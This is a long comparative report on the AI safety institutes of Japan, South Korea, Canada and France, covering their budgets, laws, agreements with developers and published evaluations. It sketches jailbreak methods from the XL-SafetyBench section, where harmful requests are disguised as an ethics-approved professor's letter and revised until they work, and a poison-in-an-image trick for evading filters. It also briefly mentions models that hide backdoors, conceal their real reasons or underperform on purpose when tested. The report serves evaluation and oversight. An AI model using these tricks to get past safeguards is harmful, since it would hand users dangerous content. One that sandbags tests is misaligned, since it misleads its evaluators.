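J-AISI signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic on 29 October 2025, the day the company's chief executive visited Takaichi. The Cabinet Office lists its main points as sharing information and good practice on evaluating models, developing tools and benchmarks to measure their abilities and risks, and exchanging views on where the technology is going. These points don't include access to unreleased models, but the office says the American institute's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI cover testing before release.

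The Cabinet Office wants J-AISI, once it has the equipment, to test new products from companies that have signed a memorandum. It also wants the institute to work with more developers in Japan and abroad. The Liberal Democratic Party went further, proposing that the world's leading developers commission the institute to evaluate their frontier models before announcing them. The British and American institutes already offer this service, so developers would need a reason to commission J-AISI. Its expertise in the Japanese language might be one reason, and access to a large market another.

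The institute deals with Japanese companies largely through task forces and working groups. It gets use cases and opinions about its tools from these groups, but not a standing right to examine a company's model.

J-AISI's report on its work up to March 2026 contains none of its own results for a named frontier model. The institute's staff took part in the Network's joint tests, where Japan did some independent runs, and it brought Japanese security firms to Singapore's contest in January 2026. J-AISI said it would test how criminals might misuse frontier models after building a suitable test environment. The Cabinet Office's list of subjects for future tests includes chemical and biological weapons.

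### Is J-AISI more than a publisher of guides?

The bluntest criticism of the institute comes from the Cabinet Office, which wrote in its April paper that J-AISI lacked the staff and resources to build evaluation tools or carry out evaluations itself, and so had only written safety guides for companies. According to the paper, the institute had not examined AI systems for hidden backdoors, deliberate malfunctions or attempts to steer people's opinions. In January, METI had already called the institute's staff and budget weak in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), a plan for the new money.

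The Cabinet Office does not think J-AISI coordinates well either. It believes the institute has failed to direct the national laboratories' work and merely uses their results. It cites as examples the NII dataset and a tool for automatically detecting harmful output. Contractors including the electronics company NEC built the tool, and J-AISI published it as its own.

Some of this criticism goes too far. The Cabinet Office had reasons to stress the institute's weaknesses, because it was arguing for a larger institute and would gain partial control of it under the party's plan. The description "only guides" leaves out the testing tool and the joint tests. Paying NEC to write software is no worse than writing it in-house if J-AISI's staff understand the result well enough to judge and improve it. Borrowing from national laboratories makes sense for an office of 30, since the laboratories already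 employ AI safety researchers.

J-AISI argues in its defence that companies find safety easier to understand when it comes with advice on using AI, and that technology alone cannot solve every problem. These arguments justify writing guides, but they don't answer the complaint about frontier models. The institute itself lists in-house evaluation among the abilities it still has to develop. On the evidence of spring 2026, the criticism is largely right about the most powerful systems but unfair about ordinary business applications.

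The Cabinet Office's remedy would keep much of the cooperative structure. Industry and researchers would build the benchmarks together, and the government would have enough skill of its own to use them and act on the results. The central office would still need more evaluators to notice when a partner's test is faulty.

### A possible role in investigations

In 2026 the government began to link the institute's future to changes in the AI law. On 10 July, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *人工知能戦略本部* (2026), Takaichi said Japan would review the law so that the government could evaluate high-performance AI, and would strengthen J-AISI at the same time. ASCII's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026) reports that on 9 November, at an online meeting on AI security hosted by France, she offered to use J-AISI's knowledge to deepen cooperation with other countries on assessing risks and sharing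 information. Japan nevertheless declined to join the meeting's document on safety measures. The government's spokesman, Minoru Kihara, said it was still considering its response and should not commit itself to a particular approach.

A firmer proposal followed on 27 November, when a government panel outlined a bill to give the state more authority over advanced AI services. Under the present law, the government can investigate providers and give them guidance, but its authority is weak, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*. Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA* (2026), citing the draft, reports that companies can decide whether to answer and that some have not cooperated. Under the bill, the government would first recommend a correction and then, if the company ignored it without good reason, issue an order. It could penalize a company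 that defied the order or refused a request for reports. The rules would also apply to foreign providers with enough users in Japan.

Infobae reports that J-AISI could carry out the technical investigations. That would give its work some legal force, which so far only the EU AI Office clearly has among the six bodies. But a duty to send in reports would not in itself require developers to hand over a model for testing, and the draft leaves open whether officials may inspect a company's premises. Developers have a chance to influence these details. Anthropic, OpenAI's Japanese arm and the telecoms company NTT gave their views on the changes at a closed meeting, according to SBS's *일본, AI 안전 의무 법제화 추진…위반 시 벌칙 신설*. The government is expected to submit the bill in the 2027 session of parliament, which gives J-AISI little time to hire people who could carry out the investigations.

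## South Korea's institute and the AI Basic Act

South Korea already has a law of the kind Japan is drafting. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, a month after the country's AI safety institute opened, and the Act took effect in January 2026. It has an article on the institute and places safety duties on developers of very large models. The science minister is responsible for enforcing the Act, while the institute can only study, test and advise.

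### A unit inside a national laboratory

The institute (Korea AISI) opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. The Ministry of Science and ICT set it up as a follow-up to the Seoul summit, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024). It is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a government-funded laboratory. ETRI lists it beside its own research laboratories, and Korea AISI's *AISI Career* sends applicants to ETRI's recruitment site. Being part of ETRI gives the institute engineers from related fields close at hand. But soon after it opened, The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* reported that its position under ETRI had left it short of people, particularly for international work.

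About 30 Korea AISI researchers attended a workshop at the institute in January 2026, so it had at least that many research staff at the time. Japan's institute had about that many people in total, so Korea AISI may have had more who could test a model. Its budget is harder to compare. Yoo (2025) reports in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* that the institute expected "sharply increased funding" in 2026 and planned to spend it on testing capacity and partnerships with groups such as Scale AI, but gives no amount.

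The director, Kim Myuhng-joo, is a computer security specialist who helped draft the AI Basic Act. Korea AISI's web page *AISI Leadership* describes the institute as "a sherpa, a trusted, experienced companion". At the opening, Kim told reporters that the institute was not a regulatory agency and would make sure that safety rules did not become obstacles for companies.

### What the AI Basic Act requires

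Article 12 of the Act allows the science minister to run an AI safety institute. Its tasks are to analyse risks, research safety policy, develop evaluation methods and standards, and cooperate with other countries. It also helps developers and the ministry with the safety duties in Article 32.

Those duties apply only to AI systems trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a threshold set by the decree that accompanies the Act. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the minister. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. By that estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations,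 less than a tenth of the threshold.

Most Korean models are probably well below the threshold in Article 32. The Act also covers foreign companies whose systems affect people in South Korea, so in practice the article applies mainly to American developers. They have to send the minister documents about how they manage risk, but they do not have to give the institute a model to test.

If the minister suspects a breach, officials can demand records, inspect a company and order it to correct the problem. The maximum fine for defying an order is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. No frontier developer would change its plans to avoid a fine that small, though it might not want to be seen defying a government order. The institute has none of these powers. When it finds a fault in a model, it can inform the developer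 and the ministry, but it relies on them to act.

The consultant Ha Min-hoe criticises the Act's coverage in *AI속도 조절론과 한국의 선택* (2026), a column for Newspim. She says the incident duty applies only to very large models, while most of the AI agents people use fall outside it. She wants the law to cover agents and to let companies report near misses without fear of punishment, as airlines do. These changes would probably help the institute more than a higher fine, because its evaluators would learn which failures happen in actual use.

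The institute also advises on policy, for example through quarterly forecasts based on a network analysis of the words in news reports. In the fourth forecast, published in May 2026, "governance" ranked first on all three measures of a word's centrality, according to Korea AISI's *네 번째 AI 안전 예측 보고서 발표* (2026). This ranking shows what journalists were writing about but is little help in judging how dangerous any model is.

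### Tests of Korean models

On 29 December 2025 the science ministry released its first safety evaluation of a Korean model, Kanana Essence 1.5, from the internet company Kakao. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) reports that the ministry used its own evaluation tools and that Kanana scored higher on several safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3. This is a modest achievement, because both foreign models dated from 2024 and developers had improved their safety training since then.

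By August 2026 the institute had evaluated 42 models, according to ministry figures in Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). All were already on the market. The newspaper found that South Korea had no procedure for checking models before release and that the institute had not tested any Korean model before launch.

The number of evaluations is a poor measure of how much other countries can learn from them. In January 2025 Kim said the institute would not disclose its results externally, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Safety Research Director*. The government made at least one exception when it announced the Kanana result, which was favorable to a Korean company. Other institutes cannot check or build on the remaining results, just as they cannot with US CAISI's unpublished reports.

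Universities and companies produce many of the Korean-language test sets. Researchers at the university KAIST and other institutions built one of these, AssurAI, a set of prompts about risks specific to Korean society (Lim, Han and colleagues, *AssurAI*, 2025). In August 2026 Kakao used it to test two of its own small models, with 1.3 and 3 billion parameters, and announced that they came first among models of similar size (The Asia Business Daily, *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation*). Kakao ran the test on its own platform, but both models are open-weight, so the institute could repeat it. That would be an easy way to find out how far to trust companies' own scores.

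The institute has also studied AI agents. Ha describes an experiment in which the institute built a social network used only by agents and attacked five Korean and foreign models there. The agents did not act as a group, but the researchers saw attempts to extract sensitive information. Korea AISI has also worked with Singapore's institute on data leaks by agents.

Unlike Singapore's institute, Korea AISI works on weapons risks. Its *AI Safety Assessment* lists models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons as a risk that needs managing at national level. From 26 to 29 January 2026, the US State Department held a technical exchange on such risks at the institute. The 11 American participants came from the department, US CAISI and two national laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Pacific Northwest. Korea AISI's *인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026) reports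 that its researchers presented work on automatically generating weapons-related test prompts and on testing agents in sealed environments. The American laboratories have weapons expertise that an AI institute can't easily hire, so this contact may be more useful to Korea AISI than another benchmark. The institute has published no scores from this work.

### XL-SafetyBench

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed public results that carry the institute's name. The benchmark tests whether models resist attacks based on life in a particular country and whether they notice local taboos. The institute deserves only part of the credit. Two of the 17 authors work there, the Korean company AIM Intelligence led the project, and other authors came from Microsoft, BMW and the telecoms company KT.

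The benchmark covers ten countries, each in one language, with 550 test cases per country. The attacks cover 25 types of harm common to all countries and 25 specific to each. One of the types specific to Korea is fraud involving *jeonse*, a system in which tenants pay a large lump-sum deposit instead of monthly rent. For each type of harm, a language model drafted requests in the local language, and two native speakers chose the best three. An attacker model then disguised each request, for example as a letter from a professor with ethics approval, and kept revising it until it worked on a target model. The researchers did this for three target models, which gave 50 × 3 × 3 = 450 attacks per country.

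In the other 100 cases, an ordinary request contains a cultural mistake. A user might ask for help organising an event and mention in passing that the name tags will be in red ink, which is offensive in South Korea. The model passes if it points out the problem without being asked. The ten frontier models tested recognised the sensitive act an average of 83.2% of the time when a short question was about the act itself, but only 49.9% of the time when the act was a detail in a longer task.

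| Model | Attacks that worked, South Korea | Attacks that worked, US | Taboos noticed, South Korea | Taboos noticed, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.4% | 80.8% | 87.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 38.9% | 3.1% | 31.0% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.3% | 40.4% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 29.1% | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 18.0% | 32.0% |
| Average of ten models | 52.8% | 34.5% | 59.8% | 69.5% |

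Gemini 3 Flash detected more Korean taboos than American ones, yet Korean attacks succeeded against it more than twice as often as American attacks. Recognising a country's customs evidently does not enable a model to recognise its frauds, so one safety score is not enough. On average, the ten models did worse against Korean attacks than against those of any other country except the United Arab Emirates.

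Choi and colleagues also tested 27 models built for particular countries, including three from South Korea. Some resisted attacks only because they were not capable enough to follow the prompts. A model that answered every attack with nonsense would have an attack success rate of 0%, so the researchers counted irrelevant and incoherent replies separately. Seven of the 27 models had attack success rates below 35%, and four of those seven gave more of these replies than refusals. A buyer comparing Korean models on attack success rate alone could easily choose the least capable one.

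The percentages overstate how often an ordinary attack would work, because the researchers kept only attacks that had already succeeded against a target model. This selection may also have affected some models more than others. GPT-5.2 graded the replies, and its grades matched those of human graders on 82.9% of a sample of attacks. That is accurate enough to support the large gaps in the table, but not differences of a few points. The researchers also cannot separate the effect of the country from the effect of its language.

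### Images, text and the workshop with Japan

A model that accepts images as well as text gives an attacker more options. Suppose it refuses a written question about how to make a poison. The attacker can put the poison's name in a picture and ask in writing how to make the substance shown. The picture and the text each look harmless to a filter that checks them separately. A red team therefore has to try combinations, varying the picture and the wording to find out which part gets past the safeguards.

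ETRI has released six models that check images and text for risks, and a benchmark called HoliSafe. KT and government grants paid for *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a test set that combines images and text about risks specific to Korean culture. None of this appears to be the institute's own work.

The institute presented its own red-teaming with images and text at its first joint technical workshop with Japan's institute, which thirty researchers and engineers from the two bodies attended on 8 and 9 October 2026. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (2026) describes the notice that the Japanese institute published a week later. On the first day, the Koreans discussed policy research and model evaluation, and the Japanese presented their work with companies in healthcare and robotics. On the second day, the Japanese explained JAI-Trust, their national benchmark project, whose eight subcommittees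 cover subjects from bias to agents. Both sides also discussed testing across languages and cultures that day.

The two institutes have much to exchange. Japan's detailed example of red-teaming deals with a text system, so Korean experience with images would fill a gap. Japan had also begun to measure how well models write attack code. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22 points out of 16, and the open-weight GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80. But the notice includes no results from the Korean red-teaming, and the institutes announced neither a signed agreement nor a plan for joint work. For now, the workshop is evidence of contact between their engineers, which is more useful than a meeting between directors.

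### Agreements with developers

The institute's formal ties are strongest with Korean companies. It leads a consortium of 24 companies and research organisations, launched on the institute's opening day, to which each member offered to contribute. In January 2025 Kim said the institute would develop a risk management system with companies including LG, Naver and Kakao. These arrangements help the institute learn how developers work, but they give it no right to examine a model before release. Its agreement with Canada's institute covers sharing methods and red-teaming.

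South Korea gets access to OpenAI's best models through the Korea Internet & Security Agency, which handles hacking incidents, rather than Korea AISI. In May 2026 the country joined a programme in which OpenAI gives selected governments its latest models for defence against cyberattacks, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Becomes Third Country Globally to Join OpenAI GTAC*. The agency runs the Korean side, where its job is to find and fix weaknesses in Korean systems. The programme does not appear to include a general safety evaluation of the models. Japan joined too, but its institute signed its own memorandum with OpenAI that month. Korea AISI will need similar terms, or a close working arrangement with the internet agency, if it wants to study these models beyond what any paying customer can do.

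### What testing a domestic industry adds

Choi Hyung-du, an opposition lawmaker, doubts that South Korea can reach the frontier in language models but wants a Korean model that expresses the country's culture, he says in OhmyNews' *AI의 진짜 위협은 인류 멸종? 더 시급한 게 있다* (2026). Kim Hyun of the ruling party considers the debate about slowing AI down a matter for companies already at the frontier. If Korea remains behind the frontier, dangerous new abilities will appear first in American or Chinese models, and an institute that mostly tests Korean models will learn about them late.

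Testing Korean models is still useful. Kim Hyun says in OhmyNews' *AI로 인류 멸종? 한국은 다른 것부터 고민해야 한다* (2026) that the government has chosen three consortia, led by SK Telecom, Kakao and KT, to offer a free chatbot to the whole population by the end of 2026. Millions of people may rely on these systems for advice, and British and American institutes have little reason to test them in Korean. XL-SafetyBench also shows that testers with local knowledge can find faults in foreign models through ordinary customer access.

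A domestic industry also gives evaluators models to practise on. The institute could ask a Korean developer for a version of its model without safeguards, the model's unedited reasoning or details of the training data, which American companies guard closely. Its staff could then learn to elicit dangerous abilities on a model where mistakes matter less, and show foreign developers that they can keep secrets. Japan has fewer domestic models to practise on and Singapore fewer still, so this may be South Korea's best way to gain more access to foreign models. The institute has barely used the opportunity. The developers are nearby and the government is funding some of their models, yet by August 2026 the institute had not tested any Korean model before the model was launched.

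## Canada's institute and its use of outside researchers

Canada announced the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute on 12 November 2024, two weeks before South Korea opened its own. Canada committed more than half of its institute's first budget to researchers outside government, whereas South Korea gathered its researchers in a national laboratory.

### An office and two research streams

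According to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), a dedicated office in the federal innovation department oversees the institute's research agenda and deals with foreign partners. Most of the research happens outside this office. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity that also runs the national AI research strategy, gives grants to experts who choose their own questions. The National Research Council (NRC), the government's main research organisation, carries out projects that the government chooses, such as work on cybersecurity or joint studies with other institutes.

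The original budget was C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year. That is about US$7 million at the November 2024 exchange rate, less than a tenth of UK AISI's annual funding. CIFAR receives C$27 million of the total, which leaves C$23 million, or C$4.6 million a year, for the office, the NRC's projects and everything else. If each employee costs C$150,000 a year, that would pay for about 30 people and no computing power. The estimate is rough, because the NRC may pay some of its scientists from its general budget.

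The institute's headcount is unclear. Its web page, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, gave no staff number in July 2026. The page described the institute's goal as advancing the science of AI safety so that governments can understand the risks of advanced AI and act on them. Those risks include AI-generated fraud and impersonation, and systems that make human oversight harder.

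The institute began without legal powers over developers. The government had planned an AI law to accompany it, but the bill died in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended. At the launch, a senior official told The Logic that the institute's mandate included testing models, but that the government was still deciding which risks to check for and whether to test before release.

### What the grants paid for

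*A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025. An even split of the C$27 million over five years would have been C$5.4 million a year, so the programme started slowly. Ten of the projects received C$100,000 each, according to iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*. That probably pays for one junior researcher for about a year. The other C$1.4 million went to two longer projects with larger teams.

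Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and Turing Award winner, leads one of the ten projects, which examines the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions. A model might, for instance, reject a loan application because of the applicant's postcode but give low income as the reason. An evaluator who read only the explanation would miss the fault. Other small grants support a tool for detecting foreign interference and research on stopping models from memorising private information in their training data. The two larger projects deal with AI-generated fakes that enter the justice system as evidence and with dialect bias, which makes a model work less well for people who speak a minority form of a language.

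Few of these subjects involve weapons or hacking. *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) reports that the programme would initially focus on current and emerging risks rather than on the possibility that far more intelligent AI could threaten human survival. A month after the launch, *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch* (da Mota and Cass-Beggs, 2024) had asked whether the institute would prioritise the most serious risks of the next generation of AI. The first grants largely justify that doubt, though Bengio's project is relevant to any system that might conceal what it is doing.

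CIFAR's review of the year also highlights a study in which the Vector Institute, a Toronto AI research centre, assessed the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading models. Davidson's summary does not include scores.

### Published tests and guidance

By late 2025 the NRC side had started 13 projects, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister. They cover deepfake detection, robot safety, the risks of autonomous agents, and benchmarks for AI models. The clearest published result with a Canadian contribution is the study of judge models that NRC researchers wrote with Singapore's IMDA. The institute also contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to the Network's language tests.

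The institute and Australia jointly lead the Network's research on synthetic content, meaning text, images or sound that AI has generated or altered. They published a research agenda in July 2025. The agenda helps other institutes choose what to study, but it contains questions rather than test results.

On 8 July 2026 the Canadian AI Safety Institute published *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a blog post that recommends giving readers enough information to understand and trust an evaluation's result and use it responsibly. The AI Security Institute calls the post "a case for maximum transparency". The Canadian institute had little evaluation work of its own to apply the advice to. This was the only blog post on its web page that month, and the page listed no results from tests of named models.

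### What "AI for All" changed

The government launched a national AI strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026. The Prime Minister's Office (2026) presented it as a way to expand the institute's ability to carry out transparent evaluations. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* commits C$50 million to this expansion, which also covers technical research and tracking new risks. This equals the institute's original budget. But the commitment has no stated period, so its annual value is uncertain, and there is no breakdown of the money between CIFAR, the NRC and new staff.

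Canada's promise of transparent evaluations could matter more than the money, because the South Korean and American institutes publish so few of their results. If Canada keeps this promise, other governments will be able to check and reuse its tests. The strategy also includes a certification scheme for trustworthy AI products, and the institute would be an obvious choice to design the scheme's tests.

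Safety testing is still a small part of the strategy. Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026) puts the strategy's initial investment at C$2.7 billion, so the institute's share is just under 2%. The November 2026 budget seems to have added no funding for the institute. BetaKit's *What’s in Budget 2026 for Canadian tech?* (2026) lists none, though it does list a plan to explore a Technology Stability Board, which would assess whether advanced models are safe and remain under human control.

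On 3 December the AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced C$2 million for the institute's cybersecurity research, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). The money is for studying attacks that use AI, detecting threats earlier and making AI agents more secure. A few days before, the government had disclosed an AI-enabled attack on some of its own systems. It is unclear whether the C$2 million comes out of the C$50 million promised in June.

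### What the institute may inspect at Cohere and OpenAI

Cohere, based in Toronto, is Canada's best-known developer of large language models. The innovation department's briefing lists a memorandum of understanding with the company among the institute's partnerships for research and testing. The briefing does not give the terms, so nothing public shows that the institute may test Cohere's models before release or see their internals.

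The government also plans to buy an equity stake of up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, the company it wants to test, according to Gowling WLG. An institute inside the innovation department would then be examining a company in whose success the government has a financial interest. Publishing the terms of the memorandum and the test results would make it easier for outsiders to trust a favourable finding.

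The institute's dealings with OpenAI began after a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier for misuse connected with violence, but had not told the police, and the shooter had opened a second account. After speaking to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in March, Solomon said he would ask the institute to examine the company's model and advise his office, according to Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026).

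By April the subject had changed from the model to OpenAI's procedures. On 10 April Solomon said that the institute had gained access to all of the company's "protocols" and was working on a report (CityNews, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*, 2026). He corrected this on 30 April, saying that the institute was still working out "the parameters of exactly what they're going to get" and that sensitive information about algorithms was part of the negotiation (Narcity, *Ottawa will wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge before regulating*).

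Procedures were the right thing to ask for in this case. Solomon said OpenAI's software had flagged the shooter's account and human reviewers had decided not to report it to the police. Testing ChatGPT would reveal nothing about that decision. To judge it, the institute would need OpenAI's written criteria for reporting a user and a sample of past cases with the reviewers' decisions. It could then estimate how many dangerous users the criteria miss and how many harmless ones they would lead reviewers to report. By early March, OpenAI had not given the Canadian government even the shooter's conversations, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

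The minister has therefore described access only to safety procedures, and he withdrew his claim that the institute already had it. He did not say in April that the institute would receive a version of a model without safeguards, or that it could test a model before release. The institute's web page in July 2026 listed no report on OpenAI. Both companies have since signed the Paris call of November 2026, in which developers promise to permit some independent testing (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). That may help the institute obtain better terms.

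### Agreements with South Korea and Britain

The Canadian and Korean institutes signed a memorandum of understanding on 8 July 2026, committing to exchange information on risks, testing methods, tools and evaluations, and to consult regularly (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding*, 2026). They will also support common standards for evaluating frontier models and "explore" developing tools together. The announcement includes no joint project, budget or deadline.

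The two institutes could still learn from each other, for example if the memorandum lets Canadian staff see Korea AISI's unpublished results. The memorandum already mentions synthetic content, so a shared test of it in Korean, English and French would be an obvious first project.

Canada's partnership with Britain is older and closer. The two countries first announced cooperation on the science of AI safety in May 2024, before the Canadian institute existed. The institute and CIFAR later joined UK AISI to fund alignment research (Government of Canada, 2025). Canada pledged C$1 million through CIFAR to the British institute's Alignment Project, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. That is about 2% of the fund's total as of February 2026.

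Britain and Canada renewed the partnership on 13 October 2026. According to the British Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will work on compatible standards for AI security, share more information, and set up regular exchanges on what frontier models can do, what new risks they bring and how to evaluate them. They will share sensitive reports through the channels of Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The two governments are "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations but have not yet committed to either.

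The Five Eyes channels set this agreement apart from Canada's memorandum with South Korea. None of the other five bodies is from a Five Eyes country. UK AISI holds test results that it cannot publish safely, and through these channels Canada could learn about a dangerous capability without testing the model itself. However, the announcement does not mention sharing models, and developers may not let UK AISI pass on what it learns from unreleased ones. Staff exchanges might help more in the long run, because a Canadian evaluator who spent a year in London would come back knowing how to run such tests.

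### Buying research or building a team

Grants give the institute access to experts outside government. The government claimed in 2024 that Canada had 10% of the world's top-tier AI researchers, and most of them would have to take a large pay cut or give up a laboratory to join the civil service. A grant lets them keep their posts and bring in their students. Ten small projects cost only C$1 million, so the programme can fund several that fail for each one that produces a useful method. Professors can also criticise Cohere more freely than officials in the department responsible for its success.

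University research is less suited to routine testing. Academics build careers on new results, so they gain little from running the same test on every new model. They also need to publish, which makes it hard for them to handle an unreleased model or a sensitive report from an ally. A minister also cannot tell a grant holder to drop a project and examine OpenAI's procedures next week. When Solomon needed advice in March, he turned to the institute, which then had to negotiate with OpenAI.

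Buying research from a small community also makes independent review difficult. CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024) names the international scientific report led by Bengio as the programme's initial roadmap. Bengio also holds one of the programme's first grants and sits on the advisory board of the British fund that Canada supports. In September 2026 Canada promised C$150 million, three times the institute's original budget, to LawZero, the safety research organisation he founded. He is an obvious person to fund, and academic funders usually keep applicants out of decisions on their own projects. But a government that relies so heavily on one group of researchers needs its own staff who can tell when the group is wrong.

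NRC scientists could form the core of such a team. They are permanent public employees, they already work with Singapore's institute, and the government can direct what they study. Their projects range from deepfakes to robots, and their budget is probably a few million dollars a year, which leaves little for frontier models. If half of the C$50 million promised in June went to testing over five years, the resulting C$5 million a year might pay for 20 evaluators at C$250,000 each, including some computing power. That team could test Cohere's models regularly and make proper use of whatever access OpenAI grants, though it could not match UK AISI. CIFAR's grants could continue, since the team would need the new methods that universities are good at developing.

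## France's INESIA and the pooling of existing agencies

France launched INESIA, the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle, on 31 January 2025, a week before it hosted an AI summit in Paris. Under INESIA, four public bodies that were already testing software or studying algorithms follow a common plan. In Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025), Fabien Le Voyer, who directs the research institute's AI programme, explains that INESIA has no legal personality, so the government did not have to create a new body. The French government's *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025) called INESIA a first in Europe, which is true only if Britain is excluded, because the British institute was already more than a year old.

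### Four members and two supervisors

Two government offices steer INESIA. The DGE is the economy ministry's directorate for business, and the SGDSN coordinates defence and national security for the prime minister. The DGE tries to help French companies grow, while the SGDSN tries to protect the state, so they may want different things from the same test.

ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, is the member with the closest links to national security. According to an Assemblée nationale hearing record, a 2009 decree placed it under the SGDSN. It protects government networks and advises operators of vital services. SGDSN's *Rapport d'activité 2024* puts its staff at about 700, though few of them are likely to work on AI.

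Inria, the national research institute for computer science, coordinates the research side of France's AI strategy and leads INESIA's research programme. PEReN, a unit in the economy ministry, gives regulators technical help with digital platforms. Inria and PEReN had already worked together on software that reveals how companies such as Amazon and Booking.com set prices and rank offers. LNE, the national metrology laboratory, tests products and measuring instruments, and has tested AI systems for more than 15 years. Inria had signed agreements with each of the other three agencies in INESIA years before it was created.

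INESIA appears to have no published budget or headcount. The closest available figure is the €13.5 million for a research programme on AI evaluation that Inria launched in September 2026, according to LaLIST's *Billet : Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). Inria runs the programme as part of France 2030, the state's investment plan. Even if Inria spent the whole sum in one year, it would be less than a fifth of UK AISI's annual funding. The SGDSN's 2026 budget is much larger, at €318 million according to the Sénat, but it pays for all of ANSSI and several other services.

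### What a measurement laboratory contributes

LNE (2025) counts more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems for language, images and robotics. Most of those systems were probably much simpler than a current chatbot, but three practices from metrology, the science of measurement, apply to any test.

A result is repeatable if the same team, using the same procedure on the same system, gets nearly the same number again. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. The evaluator therefore has to run tasks several times and record everything that could change the outcome, such as the prompt, the tools and the time limit. Inria (2026) notes in a policy brief on AI agents that developers may also update a model without telling anyone, and that an agent's long-term memory can influence its results in ways that are hard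 to reconstruct. An evaluator should give the agent the same memory at the start of every run. To be sure the model has not changed, the evaluator must hold the weights or get a guarantee from the developer.

Metrologists also state the uncertainty of a result. Suppose a model solves 120 of 200 hacking tasks, or 60%. If those tasks are a random sample of the work the evaluator cares about, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The 95% margin is about 6.8 points, so a score of 64% for a rival model would be weak evidence that the rival is better. If two thirds of the variation comes from some tasks being harder than others, running every task eight times narrows the margin only to 5.7 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

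Comparing results between laboratories can expose mistakes that a laboratory would never find by repeating its own work. Suppose one laboratory runs 200 tasks on a model and gets 60%, with a margin of 6.8 points, while a second runs the same tasks on the same model and gets 75%, with a margin of 6 points. Metrologists divide the difference by the combined margin, which gives 15 ÷ √(6.8² + 6²), or about 1.7. A value above 1 suggests that the laboratories did something differently. Perhaps one gave the model better tools or stopped it sooner. The check is lenient here because both laboratories used the same tasks and so share part of their error. Such comparisons are easiest with open-weight models.

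These practices help less in deciding whether a test measures the right thing. A laboratory can check a thermometer against a known temperature, but nobody has a reference model whose ability to help build a weapon is known exactly. If a model recognises that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms, every laboratory may get the same wrong result and report a small margin of error.

### The programme for 2026 and 2027

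INESIA's members worked through 2025 without a detailed common programme. Their first, for 2026 and 2027, came out about a year after INESIA's launch and contains eleven projects, according to LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l'IA* (2026).

Four of them support regulators. INESIA is to provide evaluation tools to the 16 or more authorities that France chose to enforce the EU's AI Act. The DGE will hold quarterly meetings to keep members informed about the law. ANSSI and PEReN will build an open-source reference library for evaluating detectors of AI-generated text, images, sound and video, with help from Viginum, the agency that watches for foreign manipulation online.

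Such a library is useful because a detector's headline accuracy can mislead. If 100 of 10,000 posts are fake, a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine posts will flag 90 fakes and 495 genuine posts, so about 85% of its alarms will be false. A regulator needs to know both error rates before relying on the detector, and evaluators can measure them only on material whose origin they know. The origin may be hard to establish for posts from social networks, which the members will probably use, according to LeMagIT.

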